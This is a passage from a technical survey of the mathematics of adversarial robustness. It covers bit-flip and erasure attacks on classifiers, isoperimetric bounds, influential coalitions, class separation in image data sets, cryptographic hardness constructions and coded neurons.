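so h has a robust risk of at least 50% against one of the two rules. Without an adversary the task is easy, since either rule gives the right label on every input that occurs.

For a general class, the proof picks two rules that agree on some string z but disagree on one of its neighbours. A walk like the earlier one shows that such a string exists. The distribution then makes each relevant bit match z except with probability smaller than 1 over any polynomial in n. Every example in a polynomial-size sample will probably match z on all the relevant bits, so the sample can't distinguish the rules. Yet nearly every test input is one flip away from a string on which they disagree. Every string has some chance of appearing in this construction, so a large enough sample would eventually distinguish the rules, whereas no sample would do so for the copying functions.

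Redundancy can also make an ordinary learner robust to k flips, if each bit arrives in 2k + 1 copies and the learner first takes a majority vote over each bit's copies. Gourdeau and colleagues use this in a separate result on computing time, where they add one more bit containing the correct label to the repeated input. The learner can output that bit when there is no adversary, but an adversary can flip it. A robust learner therefore has to work out the label from the rest of the input, which may take an infeasible amount of computation even when the examples contain enough information.

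### How many flips a learner can tolerate

The distributions in these proofs are contrived, so Gourdeau and colleagues also studied milder ones. They call a distribution log-Lipschitz if changing one bit of an input changes its probability by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution is one example. They studied monotone conjunctions, which output 1 when every bit in some chosen set is 1, and found that a learner with a polynomial number of examples can tolerate a number of flips proportional to log n, but not one that grows faster.

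Two conjunctions that share no bits, each of length 2ρ, show why more flips are too many. A uniformly random input satisfies each conjunction with probability 1/2^(2ρ), so both rules will probably label every input in a modest sample 0. But at least half of all inputs have ρ or more of the second conjunction's bits set to 1. An adversary with a budget of ρ flips can set the rest, making the second rule output 1 while the first almost always still outputs 0.

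Each additional flip in the budget multiplies the number of examples needed by four. With a budget of 5 flips, about 350 examples have at least an even chance of all being labeled 0 under both rules. The same is true of about 360,000 examples with 10 flips and about 380 billion with 20. A polynomial number of examples is therefore enough only for a budget proportional to log n.

Below that threshold, there are two cases. If the true conjunction is short, the sample contains enough positive examples to identify it exactly, so the classifier's robust risk is zero at any budget. If it is long, a random input usually lacks more of the required bits than log n flips can supply, so the adversary seldom reaches a string where the learned and true rules differ.

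The threshold therefore comes from the limit on data, as Gourdeau and colleagues note in the journal version. It disappears if the learner can ask for the label of any string. Starting from all 1s, the learner sets one bit at a time to 0 and checks whether the label changes, which identifies a monotone conjunction exactly after n questions. Parity functions are also robustly learnable at any budget under log-Lipschitz distributions, because a polynomial-size sample identifies them exactly. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), shows the same for majority functions under the uniform distribution. However, parity is as fragile as any function can be when the classifier has to keep the original label.

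A later paper by the same group, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022), proved that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget, at a rate close to the factor of four per flip. It also showed that log n flips are tolerable for all k-decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules that each test at most k bits. The number of examples is polynomial, but for k = 2 and uniform inputs the paper's formula gives an exponent above 16,000, so the result has no direct practical use. For threshold neurons, the number of tolerable flips was still an open problem in 2022.

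Letting the learner ask questions about the neighbourhood of each example can also help. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, found that asking for the labels of nearby strings is not enough, since the combined number of examples and questions still has to grow exponentially with the adversary's budget ρ. In a stronger form of questioning, the learner asks whether its current classifier agrees with the true rule on every string within λ flips of an example, and receives a counterexample if it does not. This makes conjunctions efficiently learnable under any distribution if λ equals ρ, but they are not learnable at all if λ is even one less.

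The proof of that last claim again uses two rules that can't be told apart. Suppose the data contains only the string of all 0s, and the true rule is an AND of either the first ρ bits or the first ρ + 1 bits. Both rules output 0 on every string within ρ − 1 flips of the all-0s string, so no permitted question can distinguish them. An adversary with ρ flips can set the first ρ bits to 1, and the rules disagree on the resulting string. In practice, answering the stronger question would require something that searches for errors as thoroughly as the adversary and also knows the true label of each string it finds.

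### Learning to keep the original label

Two results from 2026 seem to point the other way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, for any distribution and any set of allowed corruptions. The number is proportional to the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Montasser independently proved the same when some rule in the class has no robust error. Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote.

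These results use the corrupted-instance definition, so the learner knows that every corrupted version of an example must get the example's own label. They also compare the learned classifier with the best rule in the class, which may be poor. In a class of copying functions, one flip can make any member give the wrong answer on any input. The best robust error in the class is then 100%, and every classifier matches it without seeing any data. Montasser's case, in which some rule has zero robust error, can't arise when every bit string can occur and the labels vary, because some two strings with different labels then differ in only one bit, and flipping that bit turns one into the other.

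## How many changed bits overturn a typical input

A single flip changes the output of an AND of 101 bits on only 102 of its 2¹⁰¹ inputs, so the one-bit result does not show whether a typical input is vulnerable. If the n-bit inputs are uniformly random and each label covers a fair share of them, an adversary can change the output on nearly every input with a number of flips proportional to √n. For 10,000 bits, this is about 40 to 300 flips, depending on the adversary's goal.

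### Why half of the strings are close to nearly all the others

Diochnos and colleagues consider any set that contains half of all n-bit strings and find a lower bound on how much it grows when every string within r bit flips of it is added. They use an isoperimetric inequality that Harper proved in 1966 and Nigmatullin sharpened in 1967, which shows that Hamming balls grow the least among sets of the same size. A Hamming ball consists of all strings within a given number of bit flips of a central string.

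Of the eight three-bit strings, the four with at most one 1 form a Hamming ball around 000. Changing at most one bit in these strings can produce every string except 111. The four strings that start with 0 don't form a Hamming ball, and changing at most one bit in them can produce all eight strings.

In a random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √n/2, which is 50. The strings with at most 5,000 ones form a ball that contains about half of all strings. Adding every string within 117 flips of this ball expands it to the strings with at most 5,117 ones, which make up 99% of all strings. Any other set of the same size expands at least as much, so at least 99% of strings are within 117 flips of it.

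This limits every balanced classifier, meaning one that gives each of two labels to half of the strings. To change a label, the adversary has to reach the half of the cube with the other label. Majority makes this as hard as possible because both of its sides are Hamming balls, one centred on the all-0s string and the other on the all-1s string. When n is odd, no balanced classifier has a larger share of inputs that withstand r flips than majority, for any r. Majority's mean of 4.5 flips on 101 bits is therefore the highest any balanced classifier can reach. For large n, the maximum mean is about 0.4√n, or 40 flips for 10,000 bits.

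Less balanced classifiers can be somewhat more robust on average. With 10,000 bits, the highest possible mean number of flips needed to overturn the label is about 69 if the rarer label covers 10% of strings and about 117 if it covers 1%.

### From a few errors to errors almost everywhere

Diochnos and colleagues apply the same theorem to the error region, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The adversary now has to reach one of these inputs. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of uniformly random inputs. These are the flips that are enough, whatever the task and whatever the classifier:

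| Adversary's goal | Bound for every n | Limit for large n | With 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the error from 1% to 50% | 1.52√n | 1.17√n | 152, or 117 by the limit |
| Raise the error from 1% to 99% | 3.04√n | 2.34√n | 304, or 234 by the limit |
| Make every answer wrong (mean number of flips) | 1.53√n | 1.17√n | 153, or 117 by the limit |

The limits follow from the number of ones in a string. The defender does best when all the errors lie in one Hamming ball, such as the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. Those strings have at most about 4,884 ones, so a string with 5,000 ones is about 117 flips from the nearest error.

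Making the classifier more accurate helps little. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only doubles the number of flips the adversary needs to raise the error rate to 50%, from about 117 to about 238. The bound becomes weak only when the error rate is exponentially small in n, and it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

A budget of 3.04√n bits is a smaller share of a longer input. It is 30% of the bits when n is 100, 3% when n is 10,000 and 0.3% when n is a million. For short inputs, changing that many bits may produce a quite different object.

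### Inputs that are not uniform

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the argument extends beyond uniform inputs to any distribution with concentration of measure. In such a distribution, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that has at least half of it. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than b changes away from such a set.

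The proof first shows that if the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of inputs, by probability, are within b₁ changes of an error. Suppose instead that at least half are more than b₁ changes from any error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₁) of inputs would be within b₁ changes of that group. Errors make up more than that share, so some error would be within b₁ changes of an input in the group, which is a contradiction. The second step applies the definition again, this time to the inputs within b₁ changes of an error. Because they make up more than half, all but a share α(b₂) of inputs are within b₂ changes of them, and therefore within b₁ + b₂ changes of an error.

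One important case is an input whose positions are independent of one another. Each position can have its own distribution, and it can hold a bit, a number or a whole block of data. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality due to Talagrand, which bounds the share of inputs more than b changes away from a set S:

share farther than b ≤ e^(−b²/n) ÷ Pr(S)

With n = 10,000, Pr(S) = 1% and b = 304, the right-hand side is just under 1%. So the same 304 changes raise the error rate from 1% to 99% for any independent positions, not only for fair bits. Other distributions also have this property, for example uniformly random points on a high-dimensional sphere and uniformly random orderings of n items.

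These results prove that harmful changes exist, but an adversary also has to find them. For inputs whose positions are independent, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives an attack that runs in polynomial time whenever the initial error rate is at least one over some polynomial in n.

The assumption that the bits are independent can't simply be dropped. Suppose a single fair bit is copied into all 10,000 positions. Only two inputs can occur, each with probability 1/2, and they differ in all 10,000 positions. A classifier that takes the majority of the copies withstands any 4,999 flips on either input.

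### Images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, apply isoperimetry to n-by-n images. Here n is the length of a side, so it is the square root of the number of pixels. Each pixel has h colour values. They consider any class that contains at most half of all possible images, and prove that an adversary can move most of its images out of the class by changing a few values. The share of the class that withstands

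2 + c·n·√h

changes is less than 2e^(−2c²), for any positive c.

In black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, changing 165 pixels is enough to overturn the classification of more than 99% of the images in the class. In colour images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, it takes changes to about 2,800 of the three million colour values, or roughly 0.1%.

The bound holds however small the class is. If a class had a large interior of images far from its edge, the images within a few changes of that interior would greatly outnumber it, and they would all still belong to the class. The interior can therefore be only a small part of the class. At most one class can contain more than half of all images, and it would consist mostly of random static. The theorem implies that an adversary can turn most images labelled "cat" into something else, but it doesn't guarantee that static can be turned into a cat.

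Dai and Gifford also show that this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor if the numbers of colours and brightness levels are fixed. Their example is a classifier that adds up the image's values and checks whether the total exceeds half the maximum, which is another form of majority.

The adversary can also make small changes across the whole image. For the same large colour images with 256 brightness levels, another of their theorems implies that a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels per value is enough to overturn the classification of more than 99% of any such class.

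Dai and Gifford point out that the bounds must also hold for a person labelling images on a screen, because they don't depend on how the classifier works. The theorem counts every image that the person would label "cat". For each clear photograph, there are vastly more versions with almost too much static for the person to recognise the cat, so the typical image in the class is already barely recognisable. A clear photograph may be much farther from any image that the person would label differently.

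### When the adversary must fix the positions first

So far the adversary has chosen which bits to change after seeing the input. But an attacker who has broken into 50 sensors controls those same 50 positions whatever the other sensors report. Theorists have studied this case as a voting problem, in which a coalition is a set of positions fixed before the input is drawn. The other bits are random, and the adversary sees them before setting the coalition's bits.

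Kahn, Kalai and Linial, in *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, define the influence of a set of bits as the probability that the output remains undecided after all the other bits are set at random. For a single bit, this is the chance that flipping it changes the output. In a balanced function of n bits, the influences of the single bits add up to at least 1, so they average at least 1/n. A function that copies one input bit to its output has an average of exactly 1/n, but the copied bit has all the influence.

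Kahn and colleagues proved in 1988 that the influence can't be spread evenly at that low level, because every balanced function has a bit with influence at least a constant times (log n)/n. Their proof writes the function as a weighted sum of parities. If every bit had very little influence, most of the weight would fall on parities of many bits. Each of these adds to the influence of every bit it contains, so the total influence would be too large for every bit to have so little.

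An adversary can build a coalition of bits by applying the theorem repeatedly. Suppose that changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, as with majority. Fixing the most influential bit at 1 then raises the share of inputs with output 1 by half of that bit's influence. Repeating this with the remaining bits produces a coalition of order n/log n bits that can force a 1 on any fixed share of inputs below 100%, such as 99%. Another coalition of the same order can force a 0. The result extends to all balanced functions, because each can be rearranged into a function of this kind without increasing any coalition's influence.

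Majority is far weaker than this limit, since a coalition of order √n is enough to control it. The function called Tribes has the smallest possible influence for single bits, up to a constant factor. It divides the bits into groups and outputs 1 if at least one group consists entirely of 1s. With 10,000 bits in 1,000 groups of ten, it outputs 1 on 62% of inputs:

| | Influence of one bit | Bits fixed in advance to force a 1 | Mean flips if the adversary sees the input first |
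|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.8% | about 230, for 99% of inputs | about 40 |
| Tribes | 0.07% | 10, for every input | about 1.4 |

A single bit has less than a tenth as much influence in Tribes as in majority, but anyone who controls one whole group can always force a 1. Forcing a 0 on 99% of inputs takes more bits, about 990, with one in nearly every group.

*The influence of large coalitions* (Ajtai and Linial, 1993) presents a function that resists coalitions of order n/log² n. *Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) explains that this function is an AND of many Tribes functions, each of which divides the same bits into groups differently. Each Tribes function rarely outputs 0, so their AND is nearly balanced. Capturing one group now fixes the output of only one Tribes function. To force a 0, a coalition has to break up every group of 1s in at least one Tribes function, and each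 usually has several such groups in unpredictable places.

Ajtai and Linial used a random construction, which proves that such a function exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute it. *Explicit resilient functions matching Ajtai-Linial* (Meka, 2015) gave an explicit one, and Ivanov and Viola later made it simpler and closer to balanced. Whether any function resists coalitions larger than order n/log² n is still open. The advantage over majority is large only for long inputs. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, n/log² n is 118 for 10,000 bits, compared with √n = 100 for majority. For a billion bits, it is 2.3 million, compared with about 32,000.

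The Ajtai–Linial function offers no such protection against an adversary who sees the input before choosing positions. To change a 1 to a 0, the adversary can pick one of the Tribes functions and flip a bit in each of its few groups that are all 1s, which typically takes on the order of log n flips. Majority is better against this adversary, so the right choice of function depends on whether the adversary must choose positions before seeing the input.

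Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2014), in *Influential coalitions for Boolean Functions*, constructed nearly balanced functions of n bits for which a coalition of 49% of the bits cannot force the output to 1 on some inputs. The share of such inputs shrinks only polynomially as n grows.

If the bits are biased, a small coalition may be able to force only one of the two outputs. *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an OR of n bits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/n. One bit can always force a 1. A coalition can get a 0 only if all the other bits are 0, and for a small coalition the chance of that is near 37%. Filmus and colleagues proved that for independent bits with any biases, a coalition of order n log log n/log n can always force at least one of the outputs.

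In 2004 Friedgut conjectured that small coalitions can also do this when each position holds a number or a symbol from a large alphabet, as a pixel does. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) proved the conjecture with coalitions of order n/√(log n). A few weeks later, *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem* (Friedgut, 2026) gave a simpler proof that reduces this to n/log n, the same order as for fair bits. ChatGPT-6 Astra found the simpler proof after Friedgut suggested which tools to try.

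### Real inputs and random networks

The main objection to all these bounds is that real inputs are neither uniform nor made of independent parts. A uniformly random image looks like television static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of images, and some real classes lie far apart. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't cover images, voices or other data of practical interest.

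Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated. They mention that the theory could still apply if real images are described well by a smooth function that generates them from random numbers whose distribution is concentrated. A small change to the numbers would then make only a small change to the image, so an attack on the numbers would become an attack on the image.

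*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) avoids the problem by fixing the input and making the network random. The input has d values at each position. If the first layer's weights are random in a standard way, applying the same rotation to the d values at every position doesn't change the probabilities of the network's outputs, so the fixed input can be treated as a randomly rotated one. If the network's activation functions are also odd, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so each output sign covers half of the rotated copies, ignoring outputs of exactly 0. In many dimensions, nearly all rotations are close to any given half of them, so nearly every copy is close to one with the opposite output sign.

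For 95% of random networks, changing the input by at most about 10.9/√(d − 2) of its length is enough to overturn the classification. That is 11% when d is 10,000, but the bound is useless for a colour photograph with three values per pixel. For typical inputs with many positions, the necessary change is much smaller. Daniely also proves a version for fixed-depth networks with ReLU, a common activation function that isn't odd.

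Daniely's proof doesn't show how to find the change. Daniely and Mehalel showed in 2026 that one step of gradient descent finds one with probability at least 95%. The network's output is typically no larger than some constant, its slope at the input is at least another constant, and the slope hardly changes nearby. A step of constant length can therefore take the output past zero, even though the input's length grows with the number of values. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The number of values per position must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions.

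These networks take continuous inputs, which makes the adversary's task easier. In a majority vote over 10,000 values of +1 and −1 where one side leads by 80, an adversary who can adjust the values freely can produce a tie by moving each one by 0.008. If the values have to stay at +1 or −1, the adversary must flip 40 of them.

A network with random weights is also untrained, and training could make it more or less robust. Daniely cites proofs for trained networks, but they cover only two-layer networks.

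## When the data already keep the classes apart

The proof that one erased bit can force an error relies on two possible inputs with different labels that differ in only one position. If the data contain no such pair, a classifier can withstand one erasure without an encoder. It can withstand more corruption when the classes are farther apart.

### The exact condition

Let S be the set of inputs that can occur, each with one correct label. A classifier can label every input in S correctly under any t erasures and s flips exactly when every two inputs in S with different labels differ in more than t + 2s positions.

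This is the rule t + 2s < d for error-correcting codes, except that d is now the minimum distance between inputs with different labels. The same proof shows that the condition is enough. The classifier finds the member of S closest to the damaged string in l1 distance and outputs its label, which is right even if that member isn't the original input.

The condition is also necessary, for the same reason that the rule for codes is tight. If two inputs with different labels differ in at most t + 2s positions, an adversary can turn both into the same damaged string, and any label for that string is wrong for at least one of them. For flips alone, Gourdeau and colleagues describe the condition geometrically as the requirement that the two classes still don't overlap after each is enlarged to include every string reachable from its members within the flip budget.

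Suppose 101 people vote and the winner always leads by at least 21 votes. Inputs with different winners then differ in at least 21 positions, so majority vote withstands 20 erasures or 10 flips. About 5% of all strings have such a lead, and telling those strings apart takes 97 bits, so the input has about four bits of redundancy. Restoring the whole input after 20 erasures would take at least 20 redundant bits. Preserving only the label takes far fewer, because inputs with the same label can differ in just one position.

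### Measured distances between images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image data sets. They used the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. These are the smallest distances, next to the size of change that attacks on each data set usually allow:

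| Data set | Usual attack size | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size. If the same were true of all possible images, a classifier that picks the nearest class would withstand these attacks. The proof is the same as for bits. An attack smaller than r changes the distance to each class by less than r, so the correct class, which starts at distance 0, stays closer than any class that starts at least 2r away. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on such data, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

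Trained networks fall well short of this. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 93.81% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, while the most robust network in the study had 84.69% on clean images and 52.32% under attack. Much of the shortfall appears only on new images. Under attack, one adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. For the most robust method, dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 43 to 26 percentage points.

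The measurements don't establish a worst-case guarantee. The minimum for SVHN leaves out three of the 73,257 training examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy examples. Such exceptions hardly affect an average, but if two identical images have different labels, no classifier can be correct on every input.

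The data sets are also only samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 is within twice the attack size of a differently labelled training image. If the test images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that this holds for at least 99.97% of future images. But two future images from different classes could still be close to each other, and an adversary who supplies images doesn't have to draw them from the same source as the data set.

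These distances also don't guarantee robustness to erased pixels. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only that at least one pixel value differs by that much. Two such images could in principle become identical after losing one pixel, though this is unlikely for photographs. A guarantee against erasures would require counting the pixels where images differ.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, object that some images have no certain label. They show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If the same picture can have either label, no classifier can always be right about it, even without an adversary. Requiring the same answer for all inputs near each image makes the problem worse, because it increases the overlap between classes.

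Zhang and Sun use estimates of this overlap to calculate that no classifier can have certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a proof that no allowed change alters the label. The best methods had reached 62.84% by 2023. A data set usually contains an ambiguous photograph only once, with one label, so distances between examples can't reveal the ambiguity. The ceiling depends on estimating the distribution of images from a finite sample, so it is less certain than two decimal places imply.

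### Robust classes occupy little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that some separation of this kind is also necessary in continuous spaces. Suppose an adversary can move an n-dimensional input by a straight-line distance of ε, and a classifier still labels all but a share δ of inputs correctly. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a region that occupies at most e^(−nε) of the volume the classifier assigns to that class.

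A safe input has to be at least ε from the boundary of the region with its label, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

Pal and colleagues call data in such small regions "concentrated". This differs from concentration of measure, which makes robustness harder. Small regions alone don't guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same one. Some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ if each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own region and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions.

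This condition allows exceptions, so it can hold even when the classes touch. In one of their examples, inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere. Half belong to a class whose distances from a fixed point are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere uniformly, so nearly all of it is far from that point. If the adversary can move an input by 0.01, only the outermost tenth of the first class and a negligible part of the second are vulnerable. About 95% of inputs are safe, although a guarantee for every input is impossible.

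### When a robust classifier is too hard to learn

Picking the nearest class requires knowing every possible input, and there may be too many to collect or search. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct data for which an accurate classifier is very easy to learn but a robust one requires an enormous number of examples.

In their construction, all features but one are random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is some function φ of these bits. The remaining feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. A classifier that outputs the sign of the tiny feature is always right on intact inputs. A classifier that computes φ is also always right, and it withstands any change smaller than 1 because rounding restores the bits.

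An adversary can set the tiny feature to 0 with a change of only δ. The learner then has to know φ, but if φ can be any function, the examples contain no information about its value on strings outside the sample. With 26 random bits there are about 67 million strings, so a million examples cover at most 1.5% of them. Any learner's accuracy under attack, averaged over all functions φ, is therefore below 51%.

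Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. If some classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of size δ to d features between 0 and 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples can withstand changes half that size on 99% of inputs. For CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.1, this is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros.

Real images show a milder form of the same problem. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, more training data reliably improved robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert also found directions along which images vary very little but which still allow accurate classification. A robust classifier can't use these directions as an ordinary one can, because small changes to an image can overwrite the variation along them.

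Even when a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, finding it may take too long. To prove this, Gourdeau and colleagues take any n-bit task that no fast algorithm can learn, repeat each bit 2k + 1 times, and append the correct label as a final bit. For n = 100 and k = 5, the new input has 1,101 bits. Inputs with different labels differ in at least 2k + 2 positions, so a classifier can withstand k flips.

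If a fast algorithm could learn the new task robustly, it could also learn the original task. We would convert the training examples to the longer form and run the algorithm on them. To classify a new input, we would repeat its bits and guess the last bit of the longer form. A wrong guess flips only one bit, which the robust classifier can tolerate. Since no fast algorithm can learn the original task, none can learn the new one robustly. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with k, so the only obstacle is computing time.

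### A label in one fragile bit and again in a code

The repetition construction tolerates only a small share of flipped bits. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a construction that tolerates far more by using an error-correcting code. The construction also uses a pseudorandom function F, whose output looks random to any fast algorithm that lacks F's secret key.

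To generate an input with label 0, they draw a random string x and encode x followed by F(x). For label 1, they encode x followed by the opposite of F(x). The codeword has m bits, and its decoder can correct m/8 flips. They then put the label itself in front, as a single unprotected bit. If F(x) = 1, the two possible inputs for x are

- label 0: the bit 0, then the codeword for (x, 1)
- label 1: the bit 1, then the codeword for (x, 0)

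A classifier can label an intact input by reading only its first bit. Someone who knows the key can ignore that bit, decode the rest, compute F(x) and compare it with the bit stored after x. This method is fast and works after any m/8 flips. The data also meet the separation condition, because inputs with different labels contain different codewords, and any two codewords of a code that corrects m/8 flips must differ in more than m/4 positions.

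The adversary sets the first bit to 0 on every input. A learner without the key then has to predict F(x) for a new x, and no fast algorithm can do noticeably better than chance. A few hundred examples contain enough information to identify a 256-bit key, because each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, but searching through 2²⁵⁶ keys is infeasible. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

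A second version replaces F with a fixed function that no fast program can compute much more accurately than by guessing. A robust classifier still exists, but it is too slow to use, and no fast classifier is robust even if its designer knows everything about the task. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, because some functions are provably this hard.

In another construction by Degwekar and colleagues, random noise is enough to cause the difficulty. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Without noise, linear algebra easily separates the classes. If noise flips a tenth of the bits, an exhaustive search can still separate them, but Degwekar and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can, even with help prepared in advance for that code.

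Degwekar and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier that no fast algorithm can learn, and one fast attack works against everything such algorithms do learn, then the task can be used to build a one-way function. They would be surprised if image recognition led to cryptography this way, so they suggest that for natural tasks with a robust classifier, a fast way to learn one exists but nobody has found it yet. This offers limited reassurance, because the converse doesn't cover attacks that search for weaknesses in one particular network, as attacks on real networks usually do.

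### When the attacker runs out of time

Computational difficulty can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) starts with a classifier h that a few flips can fool and adds a digital signature to its inputs. A private key produces the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the private key, forging a signature for a changed message would take too long.

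Each input now consists of the original string x, a short signature of x, and the public key encoded with an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and reports tampering otherwise.

An attacker who changes x needs a new valid signature, which a fast algorithm can't forge. Substituting a different public key would let the attacker sign anything, but the code restores the original key unless the attacker changes a fixed share of its bits. The error rate against a fast attacker is therefore almost the same as h's on intact inputs. An attacker with unlimited time can still succeed with a small corruption, by changing the few bits of x that fool h and trying every possible signature until one is valid.

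In this construction, the classifier also succeeds if it reports tampering. That may not be acceptable for a car that has to read a road sign. Garg and colleagues give another construction that always outputs a label. Attackers with limited computing time almost never defeat it, but those with unlimited time succeed about half the time. This second construction works only for a specially designed task, whereas the first can protect any classifier.

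Both depend on someone signing the input before the attacker can change it, and photographs of road signs, for example, aren't signed. Computational difficulty also can't help much if all the positions in the input are independent, because fast attacks can then find the harmful changes. Garg and colleagues also prove that, when a fast algorithm can generate the inputs, a gap between fast and unlimited attackers can exist only if some problems with easily checked solutions are hard on average.

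### Why robust learning can still succeed

The impossibility results may seem to conflict with the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, which implies that robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. If some rule in the class has no robust error, the number of examples needed to reach a robust error of ε with probability 1 − δ is proportional to

(v + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε

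where v is the VC dimension. The learner must know which corruptions are possible.

Suppose the first three of 101 bits are always equal and give the label, while the other bits are random. Inputs with different labels differ in at least three positions, so a majority vote over the first three bits is still correct after any single flip. The class of all majority votes over three of the 101 bits has 166,650 rules, one of which has no robust error, and its VC dimension is at most 17. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem therefore applies, and the number of examples needed is modest.

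Gourdeau and colleagues' one-bit learning theorem leads to the opposite conclusion for the same data if the true rule copies one of the first three bits and the classifier has to match that rule on the corrupted string. The learner can't tell from the examples which bit the rule copies, so its robust risk is at least 50% for one of these rules.

The results differ in which inputs can occur and in what counts as the correct answer after corruption:

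| Result | Possible inputs | Correct answer after corruption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit erasure theorem | Every string | Original label | No classifier withstands one erasure on every input |
| Gourdeau and colleagues | Any distribution | True label of the corrupted string | Too many examples needed to withstand one flip, except in trivial classes |
| Degwekar and colleagues | Classes more than m/4 positions apart | Original label | A fast robust classifier exists, but no fast algorithm can learn it |
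| Hanneke and Shaeiri | Some rule in the class has no robust error | Original label | Number of examples proportional to VC dimension |

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem also bounds the number of examples, not the computing time. In its exact form, the method trains a classifier on every subset of the data and takes a majority vote, which requires about 10³⁰ classifiers for 100 examples. A random sample of subsets can be used instead, but the number needed can still grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Each training run must also find a rule with as few robust errors as possible, which is infeasible for tasks like the one with the secret key.

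Prach and Lampert's example is also consistent with the theorem. The class of all functions on 26 bits has VC dimension 2²⁶, about 67 million, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success with a million examples.

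## Adding check bits: which codes restore the guarantee, and how many bits they need

If possible inputs with different labels differ in only one bit, an encoder can make them differ in more by adding check bits before any corruption occurs. For a threshold neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1, one check bit is enough to withstand any single erasure, however many inputs the neuron has. Larger corruption budgets require more check bits, and the number depends mainly on whether the encoder is designed for one particular classifier or for many.

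### The coded neuron

In *CodNN*, an encoder E turns the n input bits into m bits, and the neuron gets m new weights v₁, …, vₘ and a new threshold μ. The coded neuron outputs

sign(v₁E₁(x) + … + vₘEₘ(x) − μ)

The modified neuron's output must equal the original neuron's output for every x, even after corruption of the m encoded bits. A formula gives the new weights from the old ones, so the neuron needs no retraining.

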